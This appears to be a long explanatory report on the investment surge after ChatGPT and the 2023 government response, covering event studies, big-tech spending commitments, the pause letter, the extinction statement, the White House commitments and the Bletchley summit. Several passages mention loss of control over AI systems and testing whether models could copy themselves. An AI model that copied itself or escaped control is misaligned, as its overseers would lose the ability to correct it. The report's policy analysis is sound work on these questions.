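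The columns also rose at different times. Capital spending by the four companies did not grow in the year after ChatGPT, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue almost quadrupled. Amazon was spending less on warehouses after its pandemic expansion, while Microsoft was spending more on data centres. At first, the boom mostly moved money within existing budgets towards AI chips, and the budgets only began to grow in 2024.

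### What share prices can date

Investors can change their minds faster than companies can build data centres, so share prices are a better guide to the effect of a single event. Economists measure that effect with an event study, which uses data from earlier months to work out how strongly a share usually follows the market, and then estimates how it would have moved without the news. Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% that the market moves. If the market falls by 2%, the share should fall by 2.4%. If the share falls by only 1%, its "abnormal return" is 1.4 percentage points. Economists add up these abnormal returns over the days around the event.

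In the main study of the launch, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues tested whether investors had valued companies more highly if their employees do work that ChatGPT could speed up. They took 19,265 tasks from a database of American occupations and had one of OpenAI's models judge whether ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task took. Tasks that would need extra software to reach that speed counted half as much. They used data from online career profiles to calculate how exposed the workforce of each of 2,518 listed American companies was to ChatGPT.

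They sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the share returns of the most and least exposed groups over the eleven trading days from 30 November to 14 December 2022. IBM, Intuit and S&P Global were among the large companies with high exposure, while Starbucks, McDonald's and Walmart had low exposure. After adjustment for market movements, shares in the most exposed group returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than those in the least exposed, or almost 5% over the two weeks. Adjusting for other traits linked to share returns, such as size and profitability, reduced the gap to 0.35 points a day. The gap was about as large when the researchers left out technology companies.

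The comparison group was essential because the whole market fell by more than 4% in those two weeks, as Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang noted in an earlier version of their paper. Someone who checked only whether exposed shares rose might have concluded that investors had ignored ChatGPT. The researchers ran the same test on the periods just before and just after the window and found no significant gap between the groups. The gap that opened during the two weeks did not close over the next three months.

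That is good evidence that investors changed their view of these companies in early December 2022, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT was the only reason. Shares in companies that employ many office workers tend to rise and fall together, so thousands of them provide far fewer than thousands of independent tests. Other news also reached the market, including a rise in American interest rates on the last day of the window, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove its effect.

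Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did worse during the ban than those with less, according to a study summarised in *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024). General enthusiasm about AI wouldn't explain that difference, since the ban affected access in one country. Evidence from company announcements is less clear. Pietrzak, in *A trillion dollars race*, found significant abnormal returns for American companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023, with information technology companies gaining consistently. However, the scoping review describes a 2023 version of the same research as finding little response.

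None of these studies can show that ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 caused the years of spending that followed. Share prices in December 2022 reflected what investors expected then, but a board that approved a data centre in 2025 had three more years of news to consider. The exposed companies in the main study were mostly potential customers for AI, and the researchers concluded that investors expected them to save on labour. The study therefore did not measure companies' willingness to build AI.

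They did test for companies that sell AI or build it into their products, and three of their four measures of this were also associated with higher returns over the two weeks. One measure was Goldman Sachs's August 2023 list of AI beneficiaries, drawn up when it was already clear which shares had soared, so it is weak evidence of what investors knew in December.

### The rival causes

GPT-4 is the most serious competing explanation. Exposed shares pulled ahead again in early March 2023, and OpenAI released this much more capable model on 14 March, only three and a half months after ChatGPT. The researchers could not repeat their event study for GPT-4, because people had known for some time that it was coming and only its abilities and exact date were in doubt. Investors trade on an expected event beforehand, so price changes in the days around it reflect only what still surprised them. A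 frequently repeated figure from UCLA Anderson Review, that the exposed portfolios outperformed by 9%, covers the first four months and therefore includes the run-up to GPT-4.

Later model releases have also moved share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases from five developers, including Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Before each release, the researchers ranked shares by how closely they had followed changes in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Those that had followed these changes closely did better around the releases than those that had not. Investors were evidently still revising their expectations years after ChatGPT's release.

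OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 anyway, and Reuters reported that the company had considered launching a chat assistant with it. Without ChatGPT's hurried launch in November, the investment surge might well have started a few months later, in March or April 2023. But the free chatbot showed people who did not read technical papers what the technology could do, and GPT-4 might have attracted less attention if 100 million people, or even 30 million, had not already tried ChatGPT.

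Earlier gains from scaling had given companies something to spend the money on. By 2020, OpenAI's researchers had shown that language models improved predictably with more data and computing power. Private investment in AI of all kinds had already reached $145.4 billion in 2021, but investment in generative AI was still tiny in 2022, two years after the scaling results. Those results made the boom possible but don't explain why it began when it did. Part of the 2023 increase may also have had little to do with ChatGPT, because Microsoft's deal with OpenAI extended a partnership that began in 2019. Without that deal, generative AI would still have attracted about $15 billion in 2023, more than five times as much as in 2022.

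The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. This made borrowing more expensive and distant profits worth less, which would normally cause a slump in investment. Total private investment in AI did fall, from $113.0 billion in 2022 to $104.3 billion in 2023, but the generative part grew about ninefold. Investors therefore became much keener on generative AI despite the higher rates. The Federal Reserve began to cut rates in September 2024, which may have helped the later growth, but the largest companies were then paying for most of their data centres out of their own profits.

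From 2024 on, the companies' spending also had causes unrelated to the launch. One was revenue. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 OpenAI was earning about $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $19 billion, so cloud companies had customers who wanted more computing power than the cloud companies could supply. Another was rivals' spending, because a company that orders fewer chips may lose the supply, and then its customers, to a competitor. In January 2026 the four largest spenders expected to spend at least $640 billion combined that year. By July their forecasts totaled $720 billion to $745 billion.

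All four companies could see the same demand and might each have raised its budget independently, so those forecasts do not prove that they were reacting to one another. Competition still very probably explains some of the hurry, though nobody has measured how much. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that spreading the investment over 25 years might be "more convenient", but that the company was not in a situation where it could. A monopolist with the same customers could have made some of them wait, but Amazon's customers can go to Microsoft or Google.

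ChatGPT's launch therefore explains less of the investment as time passes. It accounts well for the change in share prices in December 2022 and for much of the start-up funding in 2023. Better models, paying customers and rivals' budgets are more direct causes of the $720 billion or more that companies plan to spend in 2026, although the launch brought some of these about sooner.

### Why it is costly to slow down later

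Companies have already promised much of the money they will spend in the coming years. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes a purchase commitment as a contract to buy equipment, power or buildings later, which stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. By October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion through these contracts and future leases, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

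According to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, leases make up $1.3 trillion of the total and other purchases $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases of up to 30 years that had not yet begun. Some of the money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer devices and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Much of it will also be included in future capital spending, so adding the two totals together would count it twice.

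A company saves less by cancelling a project once it has committed to spending money on it. If a company learns that a planned $10 billion data centre will earn only $6 billion, and it has signed nothing, it can cancel and avoid a $4 billion loss. If it has already committed to paying $7 billion, cancelling loses all $7 billion, whereas spending the remaining $3 billion and earning the $6 billion limits the loss to $4 billion. Although the project was a mistake, finishing it is now the sensible choice and need not involve stubbornness or the sunk-cost fallacy.

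Chips also lose value while they sit idle. Google expects to use its servers and networking equipment for about six years, and it spent roughly $33 billion on them in the third quarter of 2026. Leaving that equipment unused for a year would waste about $5.5 billion.

The companies have less spare cash to absorb such losses than before. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four largest spenders had $62.4 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their businesses brought in. Oracle does not expect to have cash left over again until 2028. It has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power over five years from 2027, so a slowdown at OpenAI would quickly hurt Oracle. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a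 single quarter.

Companies can still renegotiate contracts or rent capacity to others. Capacity may also arrive late. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were behind schedule. Companies can often use the same chips to train new models or to run existing ones for customers, so postponing the next model is much cheaper than switching off a data centre. But a company that postpones may lose customers to a rival's better model while still paying for the data centre.

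## How the risks of AI reached heads of government, January to July 2023

Companies reacted to ChatGPT within days, but concern about the risks of AI took about five months to reach presidents and prime ministers. By then, one country's privacy regulator had blocked the chatbot, and thousands of people, some of them leading AI researchers, had asked companies to stop training more powerful models.

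### What the public made of ChatGPT

Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied tweets posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between ChatGPT's launch and 1 February 2023. They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to classify each tweet as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards ChatGPT, and to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. One of the researchers checked 500 of the stance classifications by hand and found 87% correct. The team then looked up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires, and how each country scores on a standard set of cultural measures.

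About half the tweets were neutral, 31% were favourable and the rest were unfavourable. Programmers joined the conversation early. People in jobs that require a lot of writing joined later and liked ChatGPT less, while people in mathematical jobs liked it more. The differences were small. Each extra point of required writing skill lowered the odds of a favourable tweet, relative to a neutral one, by about 10%. Users in more individualistic countries joined sooner and were more critical.

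On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book with the help of ChatGPT and other AI tools. Authors, editors and art directors responded angrily, because they thought it was unethical and feared that it would devalue creative work and threaten their livelihoods.

The researchers could identify the occupations of fewer than a third of the users, measured associations rather than causes, and did not study politicians. Their results support the idea that the launch was a focusing event for the public, but we can judge whether it was one for governments only from what governments did. The number of tweets fell in mid-December and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version of ChatGPT, so the race between companies probably helped keep people interested.

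### Italy blocks the chatbot

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, was the first Western authority to block ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, Liguori and Foco (2023) name the breach and the "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT as the background to the regulator's urgent investigation.

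The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models. ChatGPT also gave wrong information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

*ChatGPT* (2023), published by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali on 12 April, set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, give them a way to correct or delete false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had to plan a system for verifying ages and pay for an information campaign in the Italian media. The German broadcaster DW reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April with more information about data use and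 new opt-out rights.

The Garante had therefore changed a product within a month, using an existing law. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in the meantime, so the case belonged to the Irish regulator. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

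This action is easier to trace to ChatGPT itself than any other government action in these months. The Garante was enforcing privacy law against a popular service, and its case did not depend on GPT-4 or on what future models might do.

### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

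The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and binding on every important developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories also asked for new regulators, government tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had arrived.

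The letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). By 5 May it had 27,565. Some of the early names were false because the letter had leaked onto social media before the organisers were ready to check who was signing.

The proposed six-month pause was aimed at the race between AI companies. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute wrote that it believed the companies themselves would like a pause but might feel too much competitive pressure to stop, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure on all of them at once. It suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, so that a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold. To the objection that other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was too short for that to happen.

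No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In July Musk announced an AI company of his own, xAI.

GPT-4 was the immediate cause of the letter, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press, and the text supports this. The signatories set GPT-4 as their limit and cited its technical report as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive". But they also complained that laboratories had spent "recent months" locked in an "out-of-control race", and ChatGPT had made that race public. If nobody had heard of chatbots, a similar letter about GPT-4 would probably have drawn far fewer signatures and reporters.

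The British government was not yet persuaded. In the same month it published a white paper that kept its plan to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers acknowledged that general-purpose models might not fit this plan, but wrote that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action", as Ritchie and colleagues recount. They then put £100 million into a taskforce on such models, mainly to build Britain's own capabilities and speed up the use of AI, though they also wanted the models to be safe and reliable.

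Members of Parliament were quicker to take up the warning. Damian Collins, a Conservative, cited the open letter in a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones dismissed the government's plan as "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators".

### From the White House to Hiroshima

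In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and said that he partly regretted his life's work. In 2012 he and his students at the University of Toronto had built the image-recognition system that convinced researchers of the promise of deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. That record made him harder to dismiss than a campaign group. Resigning was also stronger evidence of concern than signing an open letter, although at 75 Hinton was giving up less than a younger researcher would have.

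On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the readout from the White House (2023), President Joe Biden "dropped by" to tell them that they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. Officials asked for more openness about AI systems, better ways to check that the systems were safe and worked, and protection against attackers. The risks they listed included harm to civil rights, privacy, jobs, democracy and national security, but not extinction. They referred the companies to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

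The government promised $140 million for AI research, and leading developers agreed to let the public test their models, according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Companies Must Ensure AI Systems Are Safe*. Both steps were modest, given that Microsoft had just invested a reported $10 billion in one of those developers.

Twelve days later Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording that sounded like him. A voice-cloning program had produced it from a text that ChatGPT had drafted, according to Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I*. Judging by Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the text was about disinformation, the exploitation of personal data and inequality.

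Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI developers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, also wanted a regulator, and both men favored an international one. Altman compared it to the United Nations' nuclear agency and Marcus to the US Food and Drug Administration. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred "precision regulation". Senators from both parties supported a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Congress did not create one.

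The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. They agreed on the need to "immediately take stock" of generative AI, which was "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors". Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes both phrases. The leaders also told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process. They issued the resulting guiding principles and voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023).

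ChatGPT probably had more to do with this than the warnings about extinction did. According to a summary from the Cabinet Office of Japan (2023), the leaders discussed generative AI in general, along with "immersive" technologies such as virtual reality. Their digital ministers had already discussed AI governance on 29 and 30 April, according to a later statement by the G7 (2023) ministers, so the subject was on the agenda before Hinton's departure became news.

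### One sentence about extinction

Altman also visited London in May, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind there, met Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and discussed how serious a risk AI posed to human existence. The three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

On 30 May all three signed a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and professors from Chinese universities, but no leaders from Meta did, according to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

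The stated purpose of the statement on extinction risk was to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks of AI, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) explains. Unlike the pause letter, it contained no request for a particular law, agency or delay, so people who disagreed about all of those could sign it. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety in November.

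Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made such warnings in 2014. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately followed.

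ChatGPT alone did not lead the British government to plan a safety summit. When Sunak's ministers published their white paper in March 2023, ChatGPT had been famous for almost four months, and they responded mainly with money for British AI. By June they were planning a summit and turning the new taskforce towards safety. No comparable product had appeared in between, but Hinton, the letter's signatories and the heads of three leading companies had told them that the technology might be extremely dangerous. This is only one case, and Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in the world. Still, it is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT won the government's attention and that the warnings turned it towards the most extreme risks.

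GPT-4's own contribution is harder to isolate because the pause letter came only eight days after its release. The letter could point to GPT-4 as a more capable system, but I know of no government decision in these months that clearly depended on GPT-4 rather than on ChatGPT or the letter.

### The case against talking about extinction

Critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The first work cited in the pause letter was a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others, over which Gebru had lost her job at Google. Bender, Gebru and two co-authors rejected the letter within days. They objected to its focus on imagined future minds and pointed to the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

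The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive". It listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among its concerns and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise said that governments should deal with misuse and misinformation and also confront the risk to human existence.

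Even when two concerns are logically compatible, a busy minister may not give time to both. Leaders in Washington do not seem to have neglected present harms. Harris listed them in May, and in July Biden spoke mostly about jobs, privacy, democracy and the lessons of social media. The critics had a better case in London, where the government was preparing a summit about the most advanced models but still had no new rules for the algorithms that employers and lenders were using.

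The critics also suspected that talk of extinction suited the leading companies, because it made their products sound immensely powerful and invited rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Altman's proposal for licences gives this suspicion some support, since OpenAI could pay for lawyers and testing more easily than a start-up could. Ritchie and colleagues record a related objection, that regulating only frontier AI would centralise power, and the reply that such rules could cover a handful of the riskiest models and leave most companies alone. They are not neutral on this point, because one of them, Markus Anderljung, had helped to develop the proposal to regulate frontier AI.

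Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them, but not the pause letter, which would have delayed their next models. They may have been protecting their companies, or they may have been frightened but not trusted their rivals to stop. Self-interest is a much weaker explanation for the professors who signed the statement, since most of them had no chatbot to sell and Hinton had given up his job at Google, which had one.

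### Rules in Europe and promises in America

EU member states had been discussing general-purpose systems since before ChatGPT, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added them to its version of the AI Act. Providers would have to give information to the companies that built products on these systems, unless the systems were open source.

The negotiators later added a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which they initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations a second would take almost four months to do that many. Only a few models had passed this threshold when they proposed it. Providers of models in this category would have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act passed in March 2024 and entered into force that August.

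Training computation is only a rough measure of danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. More models will also pass the threshold over time. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train the most capable models was growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold amount would pass the threshold in about 20 months.

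The organisers of the pause letter had also suggested a computation threshold, but they wanted training to stop there, while the EU's threshold triggered extra duties. ChatGPT made it politically hard to leave general-purpose models out of the Act. The systemic-risk category came more from the worry that a few extremely large models could do exceptional damage than from ChatGPT.

China issued binding rules for generative AI in July, but the United States relied on voluntary public commitments that no law enforced. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish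 reports on what their models could and could not do, study social harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's full text of the companies' commitments, reflects both kinds of worry. The companies were to test whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, whether they could copy themselves, and whether they discriminated. The promises on dangerous capabilities are more specific than those on bias and privacy, where the companies committed only "generally" to supporting safety teams and research. This difference gives the critics of extinction talk a little support.

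Where the promises concerned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The current versions of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard were therefore exempt. The pause letter had drawn almost the same line four months earlier, but it had called on companies not to train models beyond it. Under the new promises, companies could train such models but would test them before release.

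In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" but also said that managing the risks would require new laws. He added that "all the G7 is focusing on the same thing". Four of the seven companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, soon founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. The forum helped them keep their promise to share information.

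The White House set up no way of checking the other promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check them from outside. They examined the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, including nine that joined after the first group. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the companies' publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each.

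The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so a company with a zero may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already had outsiders attacking their models before they promised to do so.

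## The Bletchley summit and the first safety institutes, June to November 2023

In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would run safety tests, but it had no way of checking them. By November, the British government had a team that could run some tests itself, and the US government had announced one. Both governments presented their plans around the time of a two-day summit at Bletchley Park in England.

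### How Britain came to host

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee had already recommended that the UK government hold a summit where governments, academics and companies would agree on international norms for designing, regulating and using AI. *AI in the UK*, the committee's digest of its report, warned that Britain would otherwise risk "passively acquiescing" to whatever the technology brought. The committee wanted the summit by the end of 2019 but thought a general law on AI would be inappropriate, as the Law Gazette reported.

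Ministers let that date pass. The proposal was still available when there was attention and political will in 2023, as the idea of a policy window would suggest, but there is little sign that Rishi Sunak took the plan from the Lords. The Lords had wanted to discuss ethics, and the heads of three AI companies suggested a summit to Sunak in May 2023.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June during a visit to Washington, and the UK government cited the previous week's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On 12 June he told technology leaders in London that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. He was also offering it as a possible seat for a global regulator, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). In March his government had decided that new rules for models like ChatGPT would be premature.

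Brexit helps to explain the ambition. Britain no longer had a vote on EU laws such as the AI Act, and it lacked America's influence over the leading companies and China's economic weight, but it could still host a summit. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the Institute for Government, observed that post-Brexit Britain would want to offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules, but that leaving the bloc had weakened any such offer.

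The UK government cited ChatGPT when it explained its new AI Safety Institute. In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", meaning that it had taken people by surprise. The comparison was odd for a paper about cooperation, since the Soviet satellite set off a race.

Matt Clifford, an investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave a more specific reason for meeting that autumn. ChatGPT had got ministers' attention, but he said the hurry was about models that nobody had yet released. His evidence to MPs, given a week after the summit, appears in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and companies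 would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment generally produced more capable models, he said, but even their makers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

### The Taskforce turns to safety

The government had started its Foundation Model Taskforce in April mainly to develop and promote the use of foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies can adapt to many uses. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, promised "sovereign" national capabilities and cited research suggesting that wide use of such models could triple productivity growth. Ministers planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. Donelan said the Taskforce would give priority to safety and reliability, but she presented these as a way to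 get businesses and the public to trust and adopt the technology.

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the Taskforce. He had signed the letter calling for a pause and had written of AI developers, "We are not powerless to slow down this race." To avoid a conflict of interest, he agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, among other measures. The Taskforce would now focus on safety research before the summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and AI companies had agreed to give it early or priority access to their models. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

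Hogarth recruited researchers from universities and companies. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a highly respected deep learning researcher, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Taskforce also relied on a few small outside organisations, because hardly anyone in government had tested a large language model. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that he had worried about attracting the right people but was "pleasantly surprised".

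Some of the advice to the Taskforce came from the companies it would be testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do* (2023) that it examine openly available models on its own computers and test the companies' private models over an API, which lets outsiders use a model without receiving a copy. He imagined a company wanting to release a model and the government replying "ok, but only if our own experts can evaluate the model" for a particular misuse.

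### The dispute over China

Hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party did not want him to invite China. His team thought any agreement would mean far less without China, and nobody was sure it would accept the invitation, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, acknowledged that concerns about Chinese surveillance were legitimate. But he argued that leaving China out of the talks would do nothing to slow its development of AI.

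China sent a delegation from its science ministry and signed the declaration. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired a session on unpredictable advances in AI. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought an agreement impossible "were wrong."

On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a session on testing AI models that was open only to "like-minded" countries, while Donelan met ministers from the wider group, including China's. When an MP asked whether China had refused to join the testing plan, Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never meant to invite China to that session. His reasons were that testing was intrusive and depended on long-standing security cooperation, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

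The first reason is stronger, because officials who test whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack have to draw on secret knowledge, which they are unlikely to share with a rival power. The separation of markets is less convincing, because anyone can download an openly released model, regardless of where its maker does business. Participants in another session on the first day had pointed out that such models "can quickly spread".

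Clifford added that China already controlled its companies more strictly than any Western country did. But some of that control exists to limit political speech, and a model that refuses to discuss politics may still help with a cyberattack.

### What the Declaration contains

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses "frontier AI" to cover both the most capable general-purpose models and dangerous specialised systems. The signatories agreed on two main dangers, deliberate misuse and the loss of control over systems that do not act as people intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

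The countries resolved to identify shared risks, build up scientific evidence about them and adopt domestic policies that might differ with "national circumstances". They also agreed to support an international network of researchers and meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged those developers to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous abilities.

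The Declaration has no thresholds, deadlines, inspections or penalties. It does not mention military uses of AI, a pause in development, or extinction, although warnings of extinction had helped to bring about the summit. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), however, participants in the summit's session on loss of control concluded that a pause in some parts of frontier development might be suitable. They also thought that existing models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models.

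Several other participants also said that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. Someone suggested treating certain models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, with "gates" to pass before release. Another suggestion was for governments to test models early in training. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists these among the more ambitious ideas for later meetings.

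The Declaration was not binding and gave no one new powers. Clifford described it as a public statement that created no formal obligations. Each signatory could do what it had already planned: the EU could finish its AI Act, Britain could avoid passing one, and China could keep its own controls. It would also be hard to show that a country had broken a promise to deepen its understanding. Because signing required so little, it is weak evidence of what any government intended.

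The list of signatories was still unusual. Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the first time that all the leading AI nations had jointly committed to addressing the global risks of AI. According to Clifford, even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious beforehand, and the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level" to find common ground. The United States and China agreed easily partly because neither had to give anything up, but officials in each country could now point to a sentence about catastrophic harm that the other had signed.

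### The agreement on testing

The race that ChatGPT had started was one of the British government's arguments for testing models itself. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Clifford told the MPs that this was responsible, but that it had worked only because OpenAI had no significant competitor with a chatbot at the time. With its next model, he said, "the commercial pressure to release it early will be very large". He also said that companies could not test properly for the worst threats to national security, because they did not know enough about those threats.

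The governments at Sunak's session on 2 November were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and the European Union also took part. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral, a young French company that releases models openly, had not been among the first signatories of the White House commitments.

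Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautiously worded. The participants acknowledged that models should be assessed before and after release for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside testing took place, and would "plan to" share results and develop common methods. Developers remained responsible for designing and running their own tests. The chair's summary is clearer about the companies, which agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models.

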